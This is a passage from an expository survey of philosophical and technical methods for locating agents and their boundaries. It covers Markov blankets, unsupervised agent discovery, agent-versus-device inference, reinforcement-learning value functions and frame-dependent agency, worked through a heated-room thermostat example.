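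Beck and Ramstead accept that Markov blankets alone aren't enough to identify objects, since every element has one at every moment. Earlier work also required an object and its blanket to consist of the same elements throughout. That requirement excludes flames, but any stretch of a fuse still counts as an object. Beck and Ramstead instead use Occam's razor, and prefer the labels that allow the simplest description of how the whole system changes.

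That description consists of three small sets of summary variables, for the environment, the boundary and the object. As in Friston's scheme, the environment and the object can influence each other only through the boundary. The algorithm repeatedly uses the current summaries to find the label that best explains each element's measurements, then uses the labels to improve the summaries. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score.

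The table gives its results for three of the four test systems. Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum along when they collide. The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system in which a single point circles on one side for a while, then crosses to the other.

| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newton's cradle, most common result | moving balls | balls at the moment of collision | balls nearly at rest |
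| Newton's cradle, second most common result | balls moving on one side | balls nearly at rest | balls moving on the other side |
| Burning fuse | flame | front and back of the burning zone | burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | the point when it is on the left | the point when it is crossing | the point when it is on the right |

An older method, which used fixed blankets and the forces between the balls, found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. Both new results match ways people see the cradle, either as a pendulum or as two groups of balls that take turns. Both fit the data, so the data don't determine a unique boundary even in this simple toy.

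The fuse is a better case for the method. The algorithm followed a flame along the fuse until the flame went out and the object label disappeared, although Friston had denied that a candle flame could have a Markov blanket. Some runs instead labelled the burnt section behind the flame as the object, but these had worse scores. Surprisingly, the environment's summary tracked the flame's position better than the flame's own summary, which mostly tracked the release of heat.

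In the Lorenz system, the labels divide up the history of one point rather than separating one part of the world from another, so an "object" in this sense can be a phase that something goes through. The same thing happened in the fourth test, a simulated cell in Particle Lenia, where particles attract and repel one another. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The membrane got a new label when it developed rotating arms. To follow one cell through its development, an observer would have to join these labels.

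The method does not distinguish agents from other objects. If one can divide the boundary into inputs and outputs, its statistics show how the object's outputs depend on past inputs, which is the object's policy. They also show how the environment responds to the object, which one could equally call the environment's policy. Cartesian frames have the same symmetry between the two sides. Beck and Ramstead say their labels are useful for prediction and data compression, and don't claim that labelled objects have a special metaphysical status.

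### Searching unlabelled recordings

Zarncke's Unsupervised Agent Discovery, from December 2025, looks for agents in particular. Zarncke worries that a recording with a variable called "player1_position" already assigns that variable to an agent. He therefore starts with unlabelled numbers that change over time, and his program processes them in five steps:

1. It removes variables that show too little activity.
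2. It groups the rest into *N* clusters according to how much information they share.
3. It checks whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak, ε.
4. If the check fails, it reduces *N* and groups the variables again.
5. It sorts each cluster's variables into sensory, active and internal ones, and treats everything else as external.

Zarncke tested the program on simulated controllers, simple machines that switch between a few states in a shared environment. When controllers shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into one agent. This follows from the definition, since interacting controllers are not independent, but it seriously limits the program's use for studying how agents interact. Zarncke expects real agents to have leaky boundaries, because an agent with a perfect boundary couldn't learn or cooperate.

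The program also merged devices that behaved identically, so several solar panels in different places that responded to sunlight in the same way came out as a single agent. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense. The panels' variables share so much information that the clustering step groups them together. The blanket check then compares the whole cluster with the outside, so it does not split it up.

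An experimenter could separate the panels by shading one of them. Zarncke notes that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* would reveal the causal structure, and that people also prod things to see whether they are agents, but he leaves interventions for later. Even with interventions, counting agents can be difficult. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that helps a human and shares the human's utility, but doesn't directly know the human's preferences. Their procedure assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they regard as a mistake to fix in future work.

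In another of their examples, the number of agents depends on how detailed the model is. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic", which predicts the reward for each action. The actor adapts to the critic's predictions, and the critic adapts to make its predictions match the rewards, so the procedure finds two agents. A coarser model, with fewer variables, has only one. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

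Zarncke also proposes ways to measure what a discovered agent remembers and wants, but the program does not yet include them. An internal variable would count as memory if its past values help predict the agent's next internal state even when the agent's other present variables are known. The thermostat's stored bit might qualify, but Zarncke warns that anything that changes slowly might too. The project continues in 2026, and according to Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke*, one aim is to let regulators detect agents without relying on what the designers say.

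### Variables, tolerance and time scale

Researchers can use data to determine which variables influence each other, how much a proposed boundary leaks, and which labels give the simplest description. But these methods all start with a list of variables, and Kenton and colleagues show how much the choice of variables matters. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings.

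| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer counts as the decision instead, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If it omits correctness, the thermometer counts as the goal. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* later drew on this point.

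Zarncke's program also needs a tolerance. Suppose two controllers draw on the same battery, and their stored bits match 60% of the time even when their sensor readings are known. They then share about 0.03 bits of information. The program could treat the controllers as separate agents with a tolerance of 0.05, but not with 0.01. Zarncke suggests choosing the tolerance that gives the best predictions, but someone still has to decide what the predictions are for.

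The time scale matters because each method has to distinguish what changes from what stays the same. Kenton and colleagues' mouse adapts between trials but not within one. One reader objected that people can change their whole policy after a single event, and that others who know this will plan for it. Zarncke's program tends to misclassify variables that rarely change during a recording, and he adjusted his simulated controllers to avoid such variables. The program could also miss an agent that learns too slowly for the learning to show during the recording.

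Beck and Ramstead set further limits by hand, including the maximum number of objects and the number of summary variables for each. They also assume simple linear dynamics and let labels change independently of the summaries. They say the algorithm divides systems sensibly but, because of these simplifications, can't be relied on for prediction.

Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, extends their algorithm to product design and makes one of these choices explicit. A designer states what an object must do, and the algorithm looks for a boundary that both fits the data and meets the requirements. If a requirement has a target τ, a tolerance ε and a weight *w*, a boundary with the predicted value φ gets the penalty

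*w* × max(0, |φ − τ| − ε)

Suppose the outside of a cup should be at 40 degrees, give or take 5, and the penalty has a weight of 2 points for each degree outside that range. A boundary that puts the outside at 52 degrees gets a penalty of 14, while one that puts it at 43 degrees gets none. If the first fits the data better by 10 points, the second still scores better overall by 4. Possati shows that gradually changing the requirements can make the preferred boundary switch abruptly from one type to another. In his simulations, the requirements dominated when the data were weak, and if the data carry no information, the requirements alone determine which boundary the algorithm finds.

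## How the choice of boundary changes which thing is the agent, 2018 to 2026

In Possati's method, a designer's requirements help determine where an object's boundary goes. The boundary determines what an agent observes, what it does and what it seems to want. The heated room is a clear example because its 42 states and the transitions between them are already known.

### Three lines in the heated room

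An analyst can draw the agent boundary around the thermostat and heater, around the thermostat alone, or around the air in the room.

| Agent | Inputs | Outputs | Memory | Apparent goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat and heater | 21 temperatures | heat, do not heat | whether the heater is on | keep the air near 20 degrees |
| Thermostat alone | 21 temperatures | switch on, switch off, leave alone | none | have the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one |
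| Air | heat, no heat | 21 temperatures | its own temperature | have the heater on half the time |

In the room's four-state cycle, the heater is on for two steps and off for two. An observer who treats the heater as part of the air's environment could say that the air's goal is to steer the heater towards this pattern, which sounds odd but fits the air's behaviour.

Suppose the room is at 19 degrees with the heater off. If the agent is the thermostat and heater, it observes 19 and heats, and its environment warms to 20. If the agent is the thermostat alone, it observes 19 and signals "switch on", and its environment turns the heater on and warms to 20. If the agent is the air, it receives heat and responds with a temperature of 20. In all three cases, the next state is 20 degrees with the heater on. The other 41 transitions don't change either, because the choice of boundary only assigns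 each part of the calculation to the agent or the environment. The basin of attraction and the target set of 19 to 21 degrees therefore stay the same.

Where we draw the agent's boundary changes how we describe a disturbance to a room, but not whether the room recovers. A draught from an open window disturbs the agent's environment if the agent is the thermostat, and the inside of the agent if the agent is the air.

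Drawing the agent's boundary around the thermostat, heater and air together makes the agent the whole system. The model then contains nothing else for the agent to observe or act on, so the agent has no interface with an environment, but the room is still an optimizing system.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) explains why the air can so easily be treated as the agent. Like Beechey and colleagues, it defines the agent as a function that produces actions and the environment as one that produces observations. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, much as in the dual of a Cartesian frame.

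### Agents and devices

One reason to call the thermostat the agent, rather than the air, might be that a goal explains its behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this kind of comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physical workings and predicting it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

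A device explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best achieves it. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of explanation, then works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour, averaging over all the rules or goals under consideration:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

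Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal. A device rule determines each move based on the previous move and whatever is directly ahead. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, which gives about 280 trillion rules.

Suppose the triangle walks 20 cells to the right along an empty corridor, with one balloon ahead and the other three behind. Under the device explanation, the first move has a probability of 1/4, the next 2/5, the next 3/6 and so on, because each repeat of a move makes the same move more likely in the same situation. The product of all 20 is 1/1,771. Under the agent explanation, the probability that the balloon ahead is the goal is 1/4. Averaged over all possible error rates, the probability of 20 best moves in a row is 1/21, so the combined probability is 1/84. The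 triangle is therefore an agent with probability 0.95. If the observer had allowed for 100 possible goals, only one of them ahead, that probability would be 0.46.

The table gives results for six of their own test cases. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so lower is better. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Movement | Device score | Agent score |
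| --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that changes direction counts as an agent only if the observer allows its goal to change. Otherwise its agent score is 92.1, and the device explanation is favored. Both explanations fit a randomly moving triangle badly, but the formula still assigns a probability of 0.92 to its being a device, because it considers only those two explanations.

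The result also depends on how the observer penalizes complicated explanations. If the penalty ignores computing time, a device explanation can include a general-purpose planner for a fixed increase in its penalty, so the agent explanation never has more than a limited advantage. Orseau and colleagues suggest a penalty that counts computing time. But it would count the time devices spend planning and not the time agents do, so everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal.

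They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". The air seems easier to classify. The rule "warm by a degree when heated and cool by a degree otherwise" predicts everything the air does, whereas explaining its behavior by a supposed goal also requires a model of how the thermostat will respond.

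This gives an observer some reason to prefer the usual boundary. But Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so their method tests one proposed agent at a time and doesn't search for boundaries.

### What the boundary changes in reinforcement learning

Many programs that learn to play video games shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that this step can belong to the environment, which then supplies small images, or to the agent, which then receives large ones. The program behaves identically either way, but some standard quantities that researchers use to analyse it depend on where the boundary is drawn.

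One is the optimal value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. If *r* is the next reward and *s*′ the next state, *Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the maximum is over the next action *a*′:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

A learner has only an estimate of *Q*. The Bellman error of that estimate is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the estimate replaces *Q*.

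In Jiang's smallest example, a learner is in situation A or B with equal probability and has only one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. Nothing happens afterwards. The learner's estimate is 0.5 for both situations. If the agent receives A and B as different states, the estimate is wrong by 0.5 in each, so the mean squared Bellman error is 0.25. If a step that makes A and B indistinguishable counts as part of the environment, the agent receives a single state with an average reward of 0.5, and the error is zero.

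A standard theorem then guarantees the learner an average reward of at least 0.5 under the coarse boundary, but only −0.5 under the fine one. The second guarantee is trivial, since no reward in the example is below zero. The learner earns 0.5 on average under both boundaries.

The best policy can change too. Suppose a game ends with a prize that the player wins with probability *p*, which is at least 0.5 and rises with good play. In an equivalent version, the player ends up in one of two rooms, each with a different winning button. If the player can't tell the rooms apart, pressing the likelier button wins with probability *p*, so playing well still matters. A player who can tell them apart always wins and has no reason to play well earlier. Jiang uses a case like this to show that a learner may gain nothing from imitating an expert with a different boundary.

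Some quantities don't depend on the boundary. Anyone can estimate the average reward of a fixed policy by running it repeatedly and averaging the rewards, without saying where the agent ends. Jiang also reworked the analysis of one common learning algorithm so that its assumptions and guarantees hold wherever the boundary is. He doesn't recommend giving up the older kind of analysis, which is mathematically easier.

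Jiang's Proposition 10 addresses the related problem of whether one can tell from data that a learner's set of candidate estimates includes the right one. Suppose the only candidate is 0.5, and rewards of 0 and 1 are equally common. The candidate is right if each reward is a coin toss, but wrong everywhere if hidden details of the situation determine the reward. With a million equally likely situations and 100 observations, the chance of seeing any situation twice is about 0.5%. Without a repeat, the two cases look the same. Jiang proves that for any amount of data there are problems in which no algorithm can do appreciably better than guessing.

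Reinforcement learning has no standard model of the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this point to a 2020 essay by Anna Harutyunyan and contrasts it with the many well-studied models of the environment. A popular learning algorithm wouldn't serve as a standard model, since it is only one example of an agent.

### Four conditions for agency

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel, Harutyunyan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agency itself. They argue that nobody can determine whether a system has agency without first making several choices, which they call a reference frame. They consider four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. These conditions come largely from *Defining Agency* (2009), in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde treat the last two as one.

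Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of what the person uses to act and observe. They add that moving the boundary can change important properties of an agent, such as its optimal policy. They cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for this claim, although Jiang argues for it elsewhere in the same paper.

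A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues use causal models to make this distinction precise. Kenton and colleagues showed that whether such a model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes.

Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees may have that as its goal, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If a reward is zero whatever happens, every action is equally good, so all behaviour is consistent with it. An observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from these.

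Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. The thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule that sets the output. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave for later work both a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a formal proof that agency depends on one.

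The four claims do not prove the conclusion, which is about any measurement of agency. The claims are only about "many" or "nearly all" systems, or about the existence of some cases. A system lacks agency if it fails even one condition, so if a stone failed at least one under every reasonable frame, the verdict on the stone would not vary, even if the verdicts on single conditions did. Abel and colleagues could answer that an observer still needs some frame to reach the verdict. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than that the verdict changes with the frame.

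### From plausible to arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, but this doesn't follow from there being several plausible choices. Whether Bohr's stick is inside the boundary depends on the activity, so someone who knows the activity has a reason to include or exclude it. The boundary is arbitrary only in the sense that the person and the stick alone don't determine it. They also suggest that one might choose the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour, which would also give a reason for the choice.

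Another possible reason is Sutton and Barto's rule that an agent ends where its absolute control ends. The boundary this rule gives need not be permanent. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta suggests that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) discusses which parts of a simple program's code are the agent and which are the environment. The answer may be unclear if the programmer wrote everything as one series of instructions. People still draw boundaries around parts that are relatively connected and stable, as they do around countries even though countries trade and exchange migrants. Connection and stability come in degrees, so some cases are unclear, but some boundaries are still better than others.

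The choice of boundary may also depend on what an analyst wants to explain. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, but describes an "agentic system" as one in which humans, AI agents and their surroundings interact. An analyst can study one AI agent or the whole system.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that agenthood is relative to several choices, such as what counts as outside and how far ahead to look, but denies that this makes it an arbitrary effect of the observer. The choices are part of specifying a description, and comparisons are valid only between systems described in the same way. For example, one could measure the influence of the thermostat and heater by counting the temperatures they could produce from 20 degrees by heating or not heating. The count is two after one step and six after five. Neither is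 the true figure, but a comparison of two heaters should use the same number of steps for both.

Barandiaran and colleagues agree that an observer can separate a system from its environment in any number of arbitrary ways, but they think a theory of agency has to solve this problem. A table, pen, computer and lamp may form a "workplace", but only because someone finds the grouping useful. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on forever. They conclude that an agent must define its own boundary, as a living cell does by producing and repairing its membrane.

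This is a stricter condition than the one Abel and colleagues took from them. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a thermostat can meet the boundary condition once somebody has drawn a line around it. It can't meet Barandiaran and colleagues' condition wherever anyone draws the line, because it doesn't build or repair itself. Their examples apply all three of their conditions:

| Case | Defines itself | Drives the interaction | Follows its own norm | Agent |
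| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming along a chemical gradient | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The condition that an agent drives the interaction could also break the symmetry between agent and environment. Barandiaran and colleagues write *S* for the state of the system and *E* for the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both, so the equations don't favour either side. But an agent sometimes also changes *p*, one of the conditions under which the two interact:

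d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *F* and *G* also depend on *p*. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in much the same way, mostly under gravity, but the diver used a few muscle movements to go from standing on solid ground to falling. In the heated room, a person who turns the dial changes how the thermostat and the air interact. Neither the thermostat nor the air does this, so neither is an agent by this standard.

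Requiring self-production works well for cells, but many supposed agents don't produce themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call robots agents only because their parts hold together mechanically or because they do something an observer finds useful. Someone who wants a theory of artificial agents may see this as a reason to reject the requirement. Even for living things, an observer has to decide how much repair and regulation is enough, though this leaves far less room for choice than drawing an arbitrary line would.

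### A property of the system or of a perspective

The main objection to frame-dependence is that it makes agency a property of a perspective and not of a system, so agency could not be objective. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) raise but do not develop this objection in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*.

The objection is too hasty, because a property can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and may be moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both speeds. Likewise, once someone has drawn a boundary around the thermostat and heater, it's a fact that the resulting system needs one bit of memory. But physics has rules for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules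 for agency. Without them, two people who disagree about whether something is an agent can't easily tell whether they disagree about the system or have only chosen different frames.

Some quantum physicists work with agents that depend on how one divides the world. *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) defines an agent by choosing an input and an output within a larger quantum system, so dividing that system differently redefines the agents. *Agency under indefinite causality* (2025) allows any grouping of inputs and outputs to define an observer if it meets conditions of consistency and identity, which some groupings fail. Moving from the global description to one agent's perspective may then deprive another observer of its agency.

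Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity. The researchers argue that genuine agency requires Class III, though Class III isn't enough by itself.

This classification also needs a boundary. By the verbal definitions, the thermostat alone is in Class I because it has no memory, while the thermostat and heater together are in Class II because they store one bit. A system that includes designers who revise the thermostat after seeing how it performs looks like Class III. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although engineers commonly use both names for the same kind of control.

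By their equations, however, even the thermostat alone is not in Class I. An observer must be able to recover the input of a Class I system from its output, apart from noise, and an observer who sees the signal "switch on" can't tell whether the room is at 12 degrees or 19. The measure may still be useful for comparing systems whose boundaries people agree on, but it doesn't remove the need to choose a boundary.

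### Boundaries between levels

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, also object to models that treat agent and environment alike. They ask how an action can start inside a system, and set aside how the system defines its boundary with the environment. In their model, the important boundary is between two levels of the system. The lower level includes the agent's body and its environment, which follow ordinary physical laws. The higher level has its own law, which determines the lower level's goals.

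They express such aims as equations between functions. Suppose the lower level stores two numbers, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. These determine two functions, *X*, which multiplies by *a*, and *Y*, which adds *b*. Let the current aim be that the order of the functions should not matter. For an input *d*, the error is

*X*(*Y*(*d*)) − *Y*(*X*(*d*)) = (2*d* + 6) − (2*d* + 3) = 3

Feedback then adjusts *a* and *b* until the error disappears, for example by reducing *b* to 0. The higher level can replace this equation with another without directly changing *a* or *b*. This changes the error, and feedback starts moving the numbers towards a new target. Ohmura and colleagues argue that the "I" that starts an action is the law that chooses the equations.

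On this account, moving the boundary between the thermostat and the air would not change which part is the agent, because both belong to the lower level. The heated room has no higher level. A program that changed the thermostat's setting according to its own rule would come closer to being a higher level.

But an analyst can also redraw the line between levels. The choice of equation must be stored somewhere, perhaps in a few cells of computer memory. If the analyst includes those cells in the lower level, the two laws become parts of one larger law, just as the thermostat and the air are both parts of the 42 transitions. Ohmura and colleagues would need a reason to keep the cells separate. Their distinction between continuous quantities in the lower level and discrete choices in the upper one may be one such reason, but an ordinary thermostat also combines a continuous temperature with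 a discrete switch.

### Writing the boundary into the model

A modeller can also accept that the boundary is a choice and include it in the description of the world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) do this in *The World Is Bigger!* for agents that are part of their environment. They want to study learners that are always smaller than their world, without artificially limiting their memory or computing power.

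Lewandowski and colleagues model the world as a very large computation in which every location follows the same local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. To predict one cell in that game a step ahead, you need the cell and its eight neighbours, and to predict it two steps ahead, you need a square of 25 cells. For any finite patch, they define a boundary that contains the information needed, along with the patch itself, to predict the patch's next state. For a three-by-three patch, this information comes from the ring of 16 cells around it.

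An agent in this world consists of three groups of cells, which hold its inputs, internal state and outputs. One function calculates the output from the input and internal state, and another updates the internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are exactly the boundary of the internal cells over some number of steps, the arrangement is equivalent to the usual one in reinforcement learning, where the agent follows a policy with memory in an environment it can only partly observe.

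This gives a precise meaning to the textbook interface without putting the agent outside the world. It also rules out some proposed boundaries, because the condition fails if a cell that the modeller hasn't listed as an input can affect the internal state within the chosen number of steps.

The condition still doesn't pick out an agent, because every finite patch of the grid has a boundary, even if all its cells are dead. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore add a measure called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past experience makes that behaviour easier to predict. An empty patch that stays empty would score close to zero. Once a modeller has specified which cells belong to each agent, the measure ranks the agents by how well they keep adapting.
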